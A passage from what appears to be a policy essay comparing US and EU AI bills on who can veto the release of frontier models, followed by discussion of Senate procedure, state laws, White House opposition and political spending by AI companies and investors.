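| Anthropic's draft | No | Partly: a court could stop use | Weak: evaluators certify themselves, and developers may pay them | Partly: a judge decides, but only if Commerce sues | No |
| SB 53 | No veto | Reports only | No | Yes, but there is no veto to protect | Not applicable |
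| EU AI Act | No | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, but open to outside pressure | Not applicable |

MONITOR has the best default and SAFE has the best testers, so a law that combined them would be stronger than either. The fourth column is harder to fix, because judges are the only American officials with secure protection. Congress could let a state attorney general, or someone a model had injured, ask a court to stop a release when the Commerce Department refuses to. A private challenger might have trouble proving an injury before the release, and judges would need technical help, but this right to sue would at least give someone outside the administration a way to act against a favored company.

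Until then, the states are the main backup, so the shift on state laws matters more than it seems. The July FRONTIER Act would have limited new state laws on audits and incident reports, which would also have helped a president who neglected the federal veto. The December bills leave states free to pass their own vetoes. A state could protect its officials from the president, but not from its governor or an industry that pays much of its taxes.

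### Votes, vetoes and campaign money

Any of these bills must first pass Congress. In September 2026 an objection in the Senate blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, so one senator can stop the attempt, much as one government could block the appointment of a judge at the World Trade Organization. The bill can still go to an ordinary vote, but getting past a filibuster usually takes 60 of the 100 senators.

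Stan reports that senators have also been negotiating the draft mentioned earlier, which would add a duty of care for AI companies. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal on a reported bill by John Thune, the Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was a long way off. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a weaker law before the new Congress met.

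Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, since SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor. But President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A law that limits how his administration uses its power over AI models therefore needs either his consent or votes from many Republicans.

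His administration has opposed much milder laws. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a frontier AI bill based on transparency. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One local race is weak evidence about voters elsewhere, but it shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and win higher office.

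Companies and investors are spending heavily on the same question. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect far more spending in 2028 than in the 2026 elections.

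This money can influence legislation without changing many election results. A legislator who knows that a fund with $125 million is looking for targets may decide not to sponsor a veto, and that decision won't be recorded as a defeat. The threat would continue after a law passed, because the same funds could support candidates who promise to repeal it or cut the new office's budget.

Money from supporters of regulation partly offsets the threat, but some of it comes from Anthropic, which the veto would regulate. Anthropic favors regulation in general, yet its draft would have made a block very hard to obtain. A veto funded mainly by a company it regulates could lose that funding the first time it blocks one of the company's models. Voters may be a steadier source of support. A poll for Transformer, where Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown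 in AI, but public support did not save Poland's tribunal.
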